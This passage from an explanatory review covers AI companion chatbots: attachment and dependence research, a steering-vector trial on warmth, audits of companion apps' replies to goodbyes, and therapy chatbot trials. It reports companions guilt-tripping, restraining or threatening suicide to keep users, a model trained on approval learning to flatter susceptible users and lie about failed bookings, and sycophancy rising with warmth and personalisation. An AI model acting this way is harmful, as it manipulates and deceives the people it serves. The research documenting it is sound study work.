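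| Reliance | Having "acted on its advice this week" | The advice may have been good |
| Attachment | "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" | People miss many things that are good for them |
| Dependence | Trying and failing to cut back | The attempt may have been half-hearted, or the use mainly for work |

Many dependence questionnaires are adapted from older ones about smartphones, social media or the internet. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, some newer scales built around addiction symptoms such as craving and withdrawal may not distinguish emotional from functional dependence. A programmer who can't meet a deadline without ChatGPT could score highly on withdrawal without feeling any bond with it.

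Attachment scales can have the opposite problem. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes the 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 participants. The scale covers emotional closeness, moral regard for the AI, and social substitution (talking to the AI in place of people). A total score would therefore combine a bond with one of its possible harms. It is also unclear whether closeness or substitution comes first. In *Behaviour authors emotion*, a first analysis suggested that substitution leads to closeness, but the effect became small and uncertain in a corrected analysis.

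### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, a model with public weights. They collected thousands of test cases that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. From these they trained a steering vector, v, which works like a persona vector for relationship-seeking. During conversations, the software added a multiple of it to the model's activations h at one layer:

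h ← h + λv

The multiplier λ set the strength of the chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour, with values of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. At −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at +1 it was very warm and social.

Steering kept the persona steadier than prompting did. In simulated tests, users asked the chatbot partway through to talk like a close friend or act more like a tool. Strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while prompted models shifted by about four.

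In the main trial, 2,028 adults signed up and 1,996 had at least one session. They talked to their chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their emotional and personal lives, and half debated UK policy. Half had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and half had one that started afresh each day. The five strengths, two kinds of topic and two memory settings made 20 combinations, with about 100 people in each. Of those who started, 91% were still taking part at the end.

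Another 1,506 people had a single session, and 87% of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later. They came from the same pool, but people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, so comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence than comparisons within them.

Raising the vector's strength made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range of strengths, but the score rose steadily with strength, so some of the effects attributed to "relationship-seeking" may be effects of sycophancy.

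### Liking fell while wanting rose

Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure of an experience, from "wanting", the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel increasingly drawn to a game that has become less fun. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this split. To measure liking, they had participants rate how engaging and likeable the chatbot was after every conversation. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, which participants rated once a week with the item about feeling sad. All ratings ran from 0 to 100.

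The main comparisons set the two warm strengths against the two cold ones. The warm chatbots scored 11 points higher for engagingness in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Their score fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points overall, while the cold chatbots' score rose by 0.19 per session. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from the rise in the cold chatbots' score. Participants did not find the warm chatbots more helpful than the cold ones at any stage.

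Separation distress, by contrast, averaged 6 points higher with the warm chatbots over the month. It rose by 1.9 points a week across the whole trial, and rose faster the warmer the chatbot was. People also felt more understood by the warm chatbots, by 10 points, but that feeling faded over the month, and faded faster with warmer chatbots.

Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in good marriages while attachment deepens, so a drop in liking isn't necessarily a bad sign. They were worried because people felt less understood while also becoming sadder about the conversations ending.

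People who discussed their own lives also scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who debated policy, while warmth added only 2.7 points. The gap between topics widened from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. People could therefore come to rely on even a fairly reserved assistant if they bring their troubles to it every day.

Memory had surprisingly little effect. Participants noticed it, rating how well the chatbot remembered them at 84 with memory and 33 without. Yet it made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot, and mostly none to attachment. It shifted their view of the chatbot from tool towards friend by only 3 points, compared with 14 for warmth. One reason may be that warmth gives an impression of being remembered. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm one rated it 13 points higher for remembering them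 than the others did. Even if Nora's manner matters more than her memory in the first month, a user of three years might be more troubled than a new user if she lost her memory.

### Why moderate warmth had the strongest effect

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5 and were lower at +1. The replies at +1 were still coherent, so poor writing doesn't explain the drop. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that claims a childhood or gushes over a stranger may have a similar effect.

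To see where ordinary products fall on this scale, the researchers gave 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 rated the replies for relationship-seeking, and the researchers matched these ratings to those of the steered Llama. The median 2025 model scored 0.28 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.39). So even without a companion persona, a typical general-purpose model was more than halfway from the unsteered Llama to the steering strength that produced the most attachment.

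If that is right, making a typical 2025 model slightly warmer would make it more appealing at first and also more likely to create attachment. Developers often train models on people's reactions to single conversations, where warmth has its greatest advantage, so they have a reason to move towards the peak even if none of them intends to make users attached. Ratings rose by about 0.95 points a year on the 10-point scale. In a separate check, one unit of λ corresponded to about 2.4 points, so a year's rise would be roughly 0.4 units. At that rate, the median would have passed +0.5 during 2026.

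That projection is rough, and developers may have changed course. In Singh and colleagues' tests, recent Claude models held back when a user grew attached. Two models with the same rating may also affect people differently, because the rating describes only their text. And the 6-point difference in separation distress is between warm and cold chatbots, so a move from 0.28 to 0.5 would probably have a much smaller effect.

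### Goodbyes, intentions and health

At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down. Participants could then say goodbye to their chatbot or leave immediately. Their pay was fixed, so they earned nothing for the extra time a goodbye took. 44% said goodbye, and they scored 66 for separation distress, compared with 36 for the rest. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies that about 28% of the single-session group did so.

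Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm chatbots, but the coldest chatbot also received many, so there was no significant difference between warm and cold overall. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest one, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other chatbots. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness, curiosity or hope for a kind word.

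Warm chatbots also raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by 6 points, and emotional topics raised it by 7.5 points. Neither had a significant effect a month after a single session. These are people's predictions about their own behaviour, and the researchers did not track what they did next.

Warm chatbots did not measurably improve participants' health more than cold ones. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connection before and after the month, and the researchers combined the answers into an emotional and a social score. The difference between warm and cold chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large average benefit or harm from warmth over four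 weeks. Warm chatbots lifted people's mood slightly more during each conversation, but this effect shrank over the month.

People who discussed their personal lives ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated policy. However, they were no worse off than people who had used the chatbot only once, whereas the policy group had improved. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that people who had emotional conversations may have missed a benefit they could have had from something else, rather than being harmed directly.

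### Whether the trial shows dependence

Over the month, liking fell while wanting rose for 23% of participants, which the paper treats as a sign that dependency is forming. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, that implies about 25% of people with warm chatbots and 21% with cold ones. The difference was larger, at one extra person in every 11, between people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot and those who debated policy with a cold one.

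Roughly a fifth of people showed falling liking and rising sadness even with a chatbot that avoided any relationship. The classification depended only on the direction of each trend. Someone whose liking fell from 80 to 79 while their sadness rose from 10 to 12 would count, though such small changes hardly suggest dependence.

The measure of wanting has another weakness. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access for good. In earlier weeks, "finished this week" had meant finished only until Monday. The final rise could reflect the approaching end as much as a craving that had built up over four weeks. Feeling sad that something is ending is also not quite the same as wanting to seek it out.

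The trial's design made that drive hard to observe. Participants earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing weeks, and they talked on a fixed schedule, so the trial couldn't show whether anyone would have struggled to cut down. The daily conversations added up to three hours and twenty minutes at most, far less than if someone talked to a companion every evening for a year. Knowing the end date in advance may also have discouraged people from becoming attached. The trial may therefore understate what happens to the heaviest users and overstate how far its own participants had moved towards dependence.

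The effects were also modest. Six points is about a fifth of the 30-point gap in separation distress between people who said goodbye and people who didn't. But because the trial assigned chatbots at random, it is good evidence that relationship-seeking behaviour itself causes some attachment, in a general population and within a month. Kirk and colleagues do not claim to have found severe dependence, and think the more likely risk is that time with chatbots displaces better activities. Ten minutes a day could hardly have displaced much, so this risk remains to be tested.

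### Whether these bonds are attachment

Attachment theory, which began with infants and their caregivers, describes an inborn tendency to seek out a protective figure when distressed. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users of AI companions show all four established signs of attachment: they stay close to the companion, suffer when they lose it, turn to it for comfort (a safe haven), and draw on it for the confidence to do other things (a secure base).

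The evidence for closeness includes a survey in which Replika users rated themselves closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. De Freitas cites the grief that followed Replika's update as evidence of loss, and studies in which companions briefly eased loneliness as evidence of comfort. De Freitas acknowledges that the evidence for a secure base is the weakest. It is mostly early reports that some people feel more connected to others or practise social skills with a companion. Several of the main studies behind the argument are also De Freitas's own.

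De Freitas calls companions "hyper" attachment targets, meaning they provoke these responses unusually strongly. A friend may be asleep, busy or critical. A pet is available and doesn't judge, but it can't discuss a job interview. A companion is always available, responds, seems to understand and approves. It can also appear to need the user. If Nora says she gets lonely in the lighthouse, the user may feel responsible for her as well as comforted by her. Leaving then means losing that comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need help. De Freitas predicts that this sense of responsibility would pull users away from other people even after controlling for attachment, but nobody has tested this yet.

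*Human-AI attachment* (Shu, Lai and He, 2026) also uses the word "attachment", but defines it as a bond without reciprocity, whereas De Freitas lists reciprocity among a companion's strengths. They disagree partly over what "reciprocity" means. De Freitas means that the companion's replies depend on what the user says, which they plainly do. But a caregiver does more than reply, and Yan cites work arguing that chatbots may imitate some functions of a close relationship without mutual obligation or sacrifice. De Freitas could answer that people also form attachments to celebrities and objects, which have no obligations to them.

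A better test might be whether the user needs this particular companion. People do not normally accept an equally kind woman as a replacement for their mother. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes studying people's inability to adapt when one specific AI relationship changes, separately from the strength of the bond and their general dependence on AI. Kirk and colleagues did not swap one warm chatbot for another, so their participants may have been attached to that particular chatbot, to being listened to, or just to a pleasant daily routine.

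### The dispute over addiction

Some clinicians describe the problem as a behavioural addiction, like gambling. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, list the core features as salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), tolerance, impaired control, distress when stopping and harm to daily life. Their example is a 30-year-old software developer who went from occasional use to several hours a day, often late at night, while talking less to her husband. She later developed psychosis. They acknowledge that one case can't establish a cause, and that her chatbot use may have been an early symptom of the psychosis. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports research suggesting that instant, effortless wish fulfilment is driving addictive use, and that chatbot design may contribute to it.

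*People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept. A common worry about such labels is that they treat new or intensive habits as illnesses before anyone has shown that the habits do harm. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) found that teenagers who overused companions commonly disengaged when they recognised the harm, returned to offline life or ran into new platform restrictions.

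Yan reviewed 51 publications, 22 of which reported original findings about how chatbot use relates to users' psychology. None supported a firm causal conclusion, and most could show only that dependence scores and problems such as loneliness occur together. Yan worked alone and did not keep full search records, so another reviewer might have chosen different studies. But the systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* likewise concludes that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on companions as a clinical disorder.

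Supporters of both views can point to the same behaviour. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares users' distress after Replika removed erotic role-play to withdrawal, while De Freitas treats it as the loss of an attachment figure. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. Questionnaire answers can look very similar whether a person misses someone or craves something.

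The difference matters for how an operator should treat a distressed user. If Carla is grieving for Nora in particular, a stable persona would spare her pain, and a substitute with the same warmth might not help. If Dev can't stop using whatever soothes him, a stable Nora could make stopping harder, and he might need limits on his use and help from other people more than he needs a stable persona.

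## Flattery, manipulation and design for engagement

Dev has tried and failed to spend less time with Nora, his AI companion, and it would be even harder if she pleaded with him whenever he said good night. A companion can also keep people using it by agreeing with everything they say. Either behavior can make money for an operator that sells subscriptions, extra messages or advertising. But so can a companion that people simply enjoy, and "manipulation" would be too broad a term to be useful if it covered all three.

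### Three replies to a goodbye

A reply is manipulative only if it both bypasses a person's judgement and serves someone else's ends. A nurse who distracts a child during an injection bypasses the child's judgement, but for the child's good. Persuasion lets people use their judgement. If Nora argues that Dev should finish a story tonight because he will forget the plot, he can weigh that and disagree. Warmth is a way of talking and need not push anyone towards a choice. With ordinary product appeal, people come back because they liked what they got last time.

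Regulators use a similar idea for dark patterns, designs that steer people against their own interests. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) notes that the US Federal Trade Commission describes these as obscuring, subverting or impairing consumers' autonomy. Software can do this without intending to. If a company's training or testing favoured a reply because it lengthened sessions, the reply serves the company even if no engineer wrote it.

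If Dev writes that he is going to bed and Nora answers, "Good night, sleep well," that isn't manipulation, even if her kindness is one reason he comes back the next day.

If she answers, "I'm always a bit sad when you go. Sleep well," the case is borderline. The reply lets Dev leave, and he may enjoy it as part of her character. But it expresses sadness when the operator has no good evidence that the software feels any, and it may make Dev feel responsible for her. The line would be manipulative if the operator kept it because it made people stay longer, but not if Dev had asked for a sentimental companion and it never delayed him.

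If she answers, "You're leaving me alone again? I have nobody else," the reply meets both parts of the definition. Her invented loneliness is irrelevant to whether Dev needs sleep, and the operator gains from any extra time Dev spends talking.

### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. People did so in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer datasets. The share rose with conversation length and exceeded half among some of the longest conversations. An app can therefore often detect when a user means to leave.

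The researchers then audited six apps, collecting 200 replies to farewells from each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before sending a stock farewell. Two of the researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics: complaining that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something the user would miss, claiming to be hurt by the departure, pressing the user with questions, ignoring the farewell, and restraining the user, for example by describing the companion grabbing the user's arm.

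Manipulative replies made up 59% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish; with it, the average would be 31%.

The replies came after only a few messages, so they did not depend on a long relationship. However, on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI the researchers talked to popular role-play characters, and a character written as a jealous lover will naturally protest at a goodbye. A character who grabs the user's arm may be acting out a drama that the user chose. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether such replies come from developers' instructions or emerge from training. The apps may also have changed since 2025.

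To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. When prompted by the software, participants said goodbye, and Jessie gave one of six replies. They could then leave at once or stay up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other adults imagined receiving one of these replies and rated how likely they were to stop using the app.

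| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something left to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea that Jessie needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

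Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. The 14-fold increase the paper claims is in the number of messages sent, compared with almost none after the neutral farewell. Measured in time, the largest effect was 82 seconds. Participants also said goodbye because the software prompted them to, so many may have had no pressing reason to leave.

People stayed after the hint because they were curious, not because they enjoyed the conversation. Anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer, probably because they wrote a quick protest and left. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% were polite. After a chatbot called Jessie described grabbing one user by the arm, the user offered to talk again after eight that evening.

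Guilt had no measurable role, but Jessie's users had known her for only 15 minutes and had little to feel guilty about. The result does not necessarily contradict *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), which argues that chatbots exploit guilt and attachment by simulating investment in the relationship. In a further experiment, which did not test guilt, the hint worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15.

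The cruder tactics, restraint and neediness, made people more likely to say they would quit and warn others, and to think the company deserved to be sued. The hint did not significantly raise any of these. A company that tracked complaints and cancellations would therefore have reason to drop the cruder tactics but keep the hint, which held people longest. If so, market pressure alone will not remove it.

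Users who recognise manipulation are partly protected from it. De Freitas (2026), in a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, reported that curiosity did less to keep people engaged when they perceived manipulative intent. But research reviewed in *AI Watchdog* (2026) found that people who recognise manipulative designs still report being influenced by them.

### Goodbyes in established relationships

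Guilt may affect users more when they already love the companion. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults about their romances with AI companions, and 13 also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but her companion's farewell made her "second-guess everything". Another told her Character.AI boyfriend that she wanted to break up, and the character threatened to kill himself. This left her afraid to try an AI relationship again.

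A third woman's companion would angrily block her during arguments. She used up her free daily messages winning him back, and then had to pay for more. Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns", because they benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and maintain relationships.

The study had 16 volunteers, some of whom had posted publicly about their companions, so it shows that these things happen but not how often. Its conclusions about design are also inferences from what the companions wrote. Another user had created the boyfriend who threatened suicide, modelling him on a mentally ill character from a book, so the threat may have come from that description and not from a plan to keep customers. It was harmful either way, and the platform could have blocked it.

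### Why training on approval rewards flattery

A company can also make its chatbot flattering without intending to. A thumbs-up records how a user felt about a reply at that moment. Someone who is told that a quarrel was entirely their sister's fault may give a thumbs-up that evening and regret the advice months later. Training uses only the thumbs-up, so it makes similar replies more likely, and after many rounds the model becomes more flattering.

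If a model can tell its users apart, the way to earn the most approval may be to flatter only those who reward it. Suppose 2% of users approve of flattery 90% of the time and of honest advice 40% of the time. The other 98% approve of flattery 30% of the time and of honest advice 70% of the time. The average approval is then:

honest advice for everyone: 0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.7 = 0.694

flattery for everyone: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.312

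flattery for the 2% only: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.7 = 0.704

Targeting susceptible users is the winning strategy, but it raises average approval by only one percentage point. A company that tracked the average could easily miss the targeting.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on approval from simulated users. In therapy-style conversations, some of these users approved when the chatbot supported a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. It identified them from background details, such as signs that a user was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot.

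Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings and backfired in others. In a booking task, the model had originally learned to lie that failed bookings had gone through. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to be exploitable, so it shows what approval training can do, not what any product does. Evidence since 2024 shows flattery and manipulation in real products, but it doesn't show that those products target susceptible users. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, and a benchmark described in *AI Watchdog* found dark patterns in roughly half of its conversations with 14 models.

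Targeting of users may be a particular risk with companions, because a companion may have months of notes about the person giving the thumbs-up. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its reply.

### Warmth and accuracy

Training a chatbot to sound warm can make it flatter users more, even when the training doesn't reward it for winning anyone's approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies to be warmer without changing their meaning or accuracy. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

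Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) reports that warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', and 8.6 points higher on medical questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.4-point average. One example in the paper is coughing to stop a heart attack. Most models' answers describe this as a hoax, while a warm model's answer began by describing coughing as "an interesting response".

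Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, so the training process itself probably did not cause the warm models' extra errors. Asking for warmth in the system prompt reduced accuracy less, and less consistently. On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as before, except that the smallest one scored lower on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so a company could run all of these tests without noticing the problem.

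However, the researchers trained the models to sound warm by using validating language as well as empathy and informality. A model that learns to validate feelings may also learn to validate false claims. Similarly, when Kirk and colleagues made their chatbot more relationship-seeking, it also became more sycophantic. The results therefore show that a common way of making a chatbot warm reduces its accuracy, but not that every warm chatbot must be less accurate. The models also date from 2024, and companies may now train theirs more carefully.

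### When the chatbot knows its user

Personalisation can have a similar effect. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Penn State and MIT had 38 US college students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which the community judged that the poster had behaved badly.

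Each model answered with no information about the user, with a student's conversation history, or with a short profile drawn from that history by software. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with history | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
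| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and that instruction may have mattered more than the facts in the profile. Some models also became more agreeable after long, unrelated conversations with no information about the student, by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini. Commercial memory systems may work differently, and the dilemmas were not the students' own. GPT 5.1's result suggests that giving a model information about a user doesn't always make it more agreeable.

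Jain and colleagues also tested whether two of the models would mirror the students' political views when explaining policies. The models did so only where they could infer those views accurately, and the shift was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Dana Calacci, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* that nobody yet knows the benefits or risks of long interactions with a like-minded AI.

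An adviser's reassurance is informative only if the adviser would sometimes withhold it. Suppose a user is equally likely to have been right or wrong in a quarrel, and the chatbot always reassures users who were right. If it also reassures a share a of those who were wrong, then

P(right | reassured) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5a) = 1 / (1 + a)

With Gemini's starting rate of 30%, reassurance raises the chance that the user was right from 50% to 77%. If the rate rises by 45 points to 75%, reassurance raises that chance only to 57%. If the chatbot reassured everyone, the chance would stay at 50%, and reassurance would give the user no evidence that they were right.

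A companion with a long memory could reach that point while its persona seemed stable. Suppose Ana tells Nora in March that her friends are selfish, and the software saves this as a fact. When Ana quarrels with one of them in June, Nora takes her side, repeating Ana's own opinion from March as if it were a second opinion. Nora would still pass a test of persona fidelity, because she has kept her dry humour and her lighthouse. Jain and colleagues make a similar point about therapy, where much of the value comes from perspectives other than the client's own.

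One suggestion is to compare a model's answer with the one it gives without any user context. If Nora sides with Ana only when she has Ana's profile, the software could prompt Nora to give the friend's side as well. It could also let Ana see which memories shaped an answer and switch them off.

### Warmth that lets people go

People have good reasons to want a warm companion. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) criticises the industry's commercial design but notes that thousands of positive reviews praise companions for being non-judgemental, emotionally stable and available at any hour. Someone who is ashamed of a problem may tell a kind chatbot about it long before telling a person. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, whose family did not understand his autism, had a companion that claimed to be autistic too. The claim was fiction, but he said the conversations helped his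 mental health and were worth the $40 he paid.

Adults may also want behaviour that would be manipulative if nobody had asked for it. Someone who chooses a jealous character for the drama has not been tricked when it acts jealous. But that defence depends on the user being able to withdraw the request. Two women in the study told their companions to stop making sexual remarks, and both companions carried on, one after apologising.

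A companion can encourage contact with other people, though the wording matters. One participant told her Replika that she wanted to go out and meet people. It agreed that she should, then added, "But until then, you always have me." That reply could reassure a nervous person or give her a reason to stay at home. A better-designed companion might ask the next day how her evening out went, and respond warmly if she had been too busy to chat.

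Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully, match the user's level of intimacy instead of raising it, and stop ending every message with a question. Flourish's record in the farewell audit suggests that letting people leave is practical. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training companions on examples of warm disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but have not yet shown that this keeps them both warm and honest.

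Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are trying to find when a helpful relationship with an AI companion starts to become harmful. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) described the project on 17 November, before it had results. The team is studying court documents from cases of alleged harm and simulating conversations between chatbots and different kinds of users. Court cases over-represent the worst outcomes, and simulated users may not bond with chatbots as real people do, so the team will need to check any warning signs it finds against ordinary users.

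The team hopes to intervene early, either by alerting the user or by changing the chatbot's replies. An alert would not change Nora's character, but Dev might ignore it, as he has ignored his own resolutions. Changing her replies could work without his cooperation, but if she became noticeably colder, he might feel that he had lost her, as Replika's users did in 2023.

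## Therapy chatbots in clinical trials and safety tests

A therapist sometimes has to tell a client something unwelcome without losing the client's trust. Nora would face the same problem if Dev's evenings with her began to harm him. Developers design therapy chatbots to handle this problem, and researchers have tested several in randomised trials. Some of these chatbots reduced depression more than waiting did, but one did no better than ChatGPT and another no better than a workbook. None of the trials tested whether a stable persona helps.

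### What a therapist must do that a friend need not

Suppose Dev talks about his loneliness with a therapy chatbot instead of Nora. A therapist has to follow a method and can't let the conversation wander as Nora can. In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), the chatbot might ask Dev to write down the thought that his friends despise him, look for evidence for and against it, and test it by inviting one of them for coffee. This involves disagreeing with Dev when Nora might only sympathise.

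A therapy chatbot also needs firmer boundaries than a companion. Nora can describe her childhood in the lighthouse because Dev knows she is fictional, but a therapy chatbot that claims a licence or its own history of depression gives him a false reason to follow its advice. It has to notice signs of danger, even if he mentions them only in passing. Unlike a companion app, which would lose a subscriber if Dev left, it should also work towards ending the therapy, because the aim is for him to manage without it.

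It seems easier for a chatbot to sound like a therapist than to do a therapist's work. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, describes research that scored a chatbot's sessions on a scale made for human therapists. The chatbot showed a lot of empathy but did not consistently adapt CBT techniques to the person.

Therapeutic alliance is the working relationship between a client and a therapist. It includes a bond of trust and agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy, and researchers measure it by asking clients to rate these things. It differs from attachment, because Carla can feel close to Nora without the two of them working towards anything. A high rating doesn't prove that the therapy is good, because a client may feel that they fully agree with a chatbot when it accepts whatever they propose.

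### The Therabot trial

Therabot was the first generative chatbot for mental health to show clinical results in a published trial, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and their colleagues at Dartmouth built it by fine-tuning a language model on therapy dialogues that experts had selected. The dialogues drew on newer forms of cognitive behavioral therapy, which add acceptance and mindfulness.

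The trial, published in March 2025, recruited 210 US adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many fell into more than one group. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

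The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review of the trial, gives the results after each period. It reports some of them as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Symptoms | After four weeks | After eight weeks |
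|---|---|---|
| Depression (0 to 27 points) | Fell 6.1 with Therabot, 2.6 on the waitlist | Fell 7.9 with Therabot, 4.2 on the waitlist |
| Generalised anxiety | d = 0.84 (95% interval 0.38 to 1.30) | d = 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Concerns about weight | d = 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | d = 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

For depression, d is roughly 0.6 at both times, based on dividing the gap between the groups by the spread in people's changes (about 6 points). Researchers calculate d in several ways, so this figure is not strictly comparable with those in the other two rows. The intervals for anxiety and weight concerns are wide, so the true effects could be modest or very large.

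On average, participants sent Therabot 260 messages and spent about six hours with it. Their alliance ratings averaged 3.59 (SD 1.27), similar to the ratings outpatients gave human therapists in other studies. The trial did not directly compare Therabot with a person. Jacobson says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* that the team had not expected people to treat the software almost like a friend. Some of the alliance may therefore have been the kind of attachment that AI companions produce.

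Trained staff read all of Therabot's replies after they were sent. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as one that gave medical advice. About 100 people sent 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in total, so staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. If each correction went to a different person, about one user in eight received one.

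The trial therefore tested Therabot with a team of people checking its work. Heinz says no generative chatbot is ready to work fully on its own in mental health. Other studies have used similar supervision. For example, human moderators monitored the conversations in a trial of Emohaa, a Chinese chatbot, according to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*. A companion app with millions of users could not easily have staff read every reply.

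### Why a 51% fall is not a 51% effect

Dartmouth announced that depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% over eight weeks among Therabot users with depression. If a fall of 7.9 points is 51%, these users started at about 15.5 points. Symptoms in the waitlist group, which did not have Therabot, fell by 4.2 points, a little over half as much. That would be a fall of about 27% if the group started at a similar level.

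People on a waitlist improve for several reasons. Many sign up for a trial when they feel especially bad, and some would soon have felt better anyway. Others get help elsewhere. In the Therabot trial, about 27% of participants were already receiving treatment, and 17 were receiving both medication and psychotherapy.

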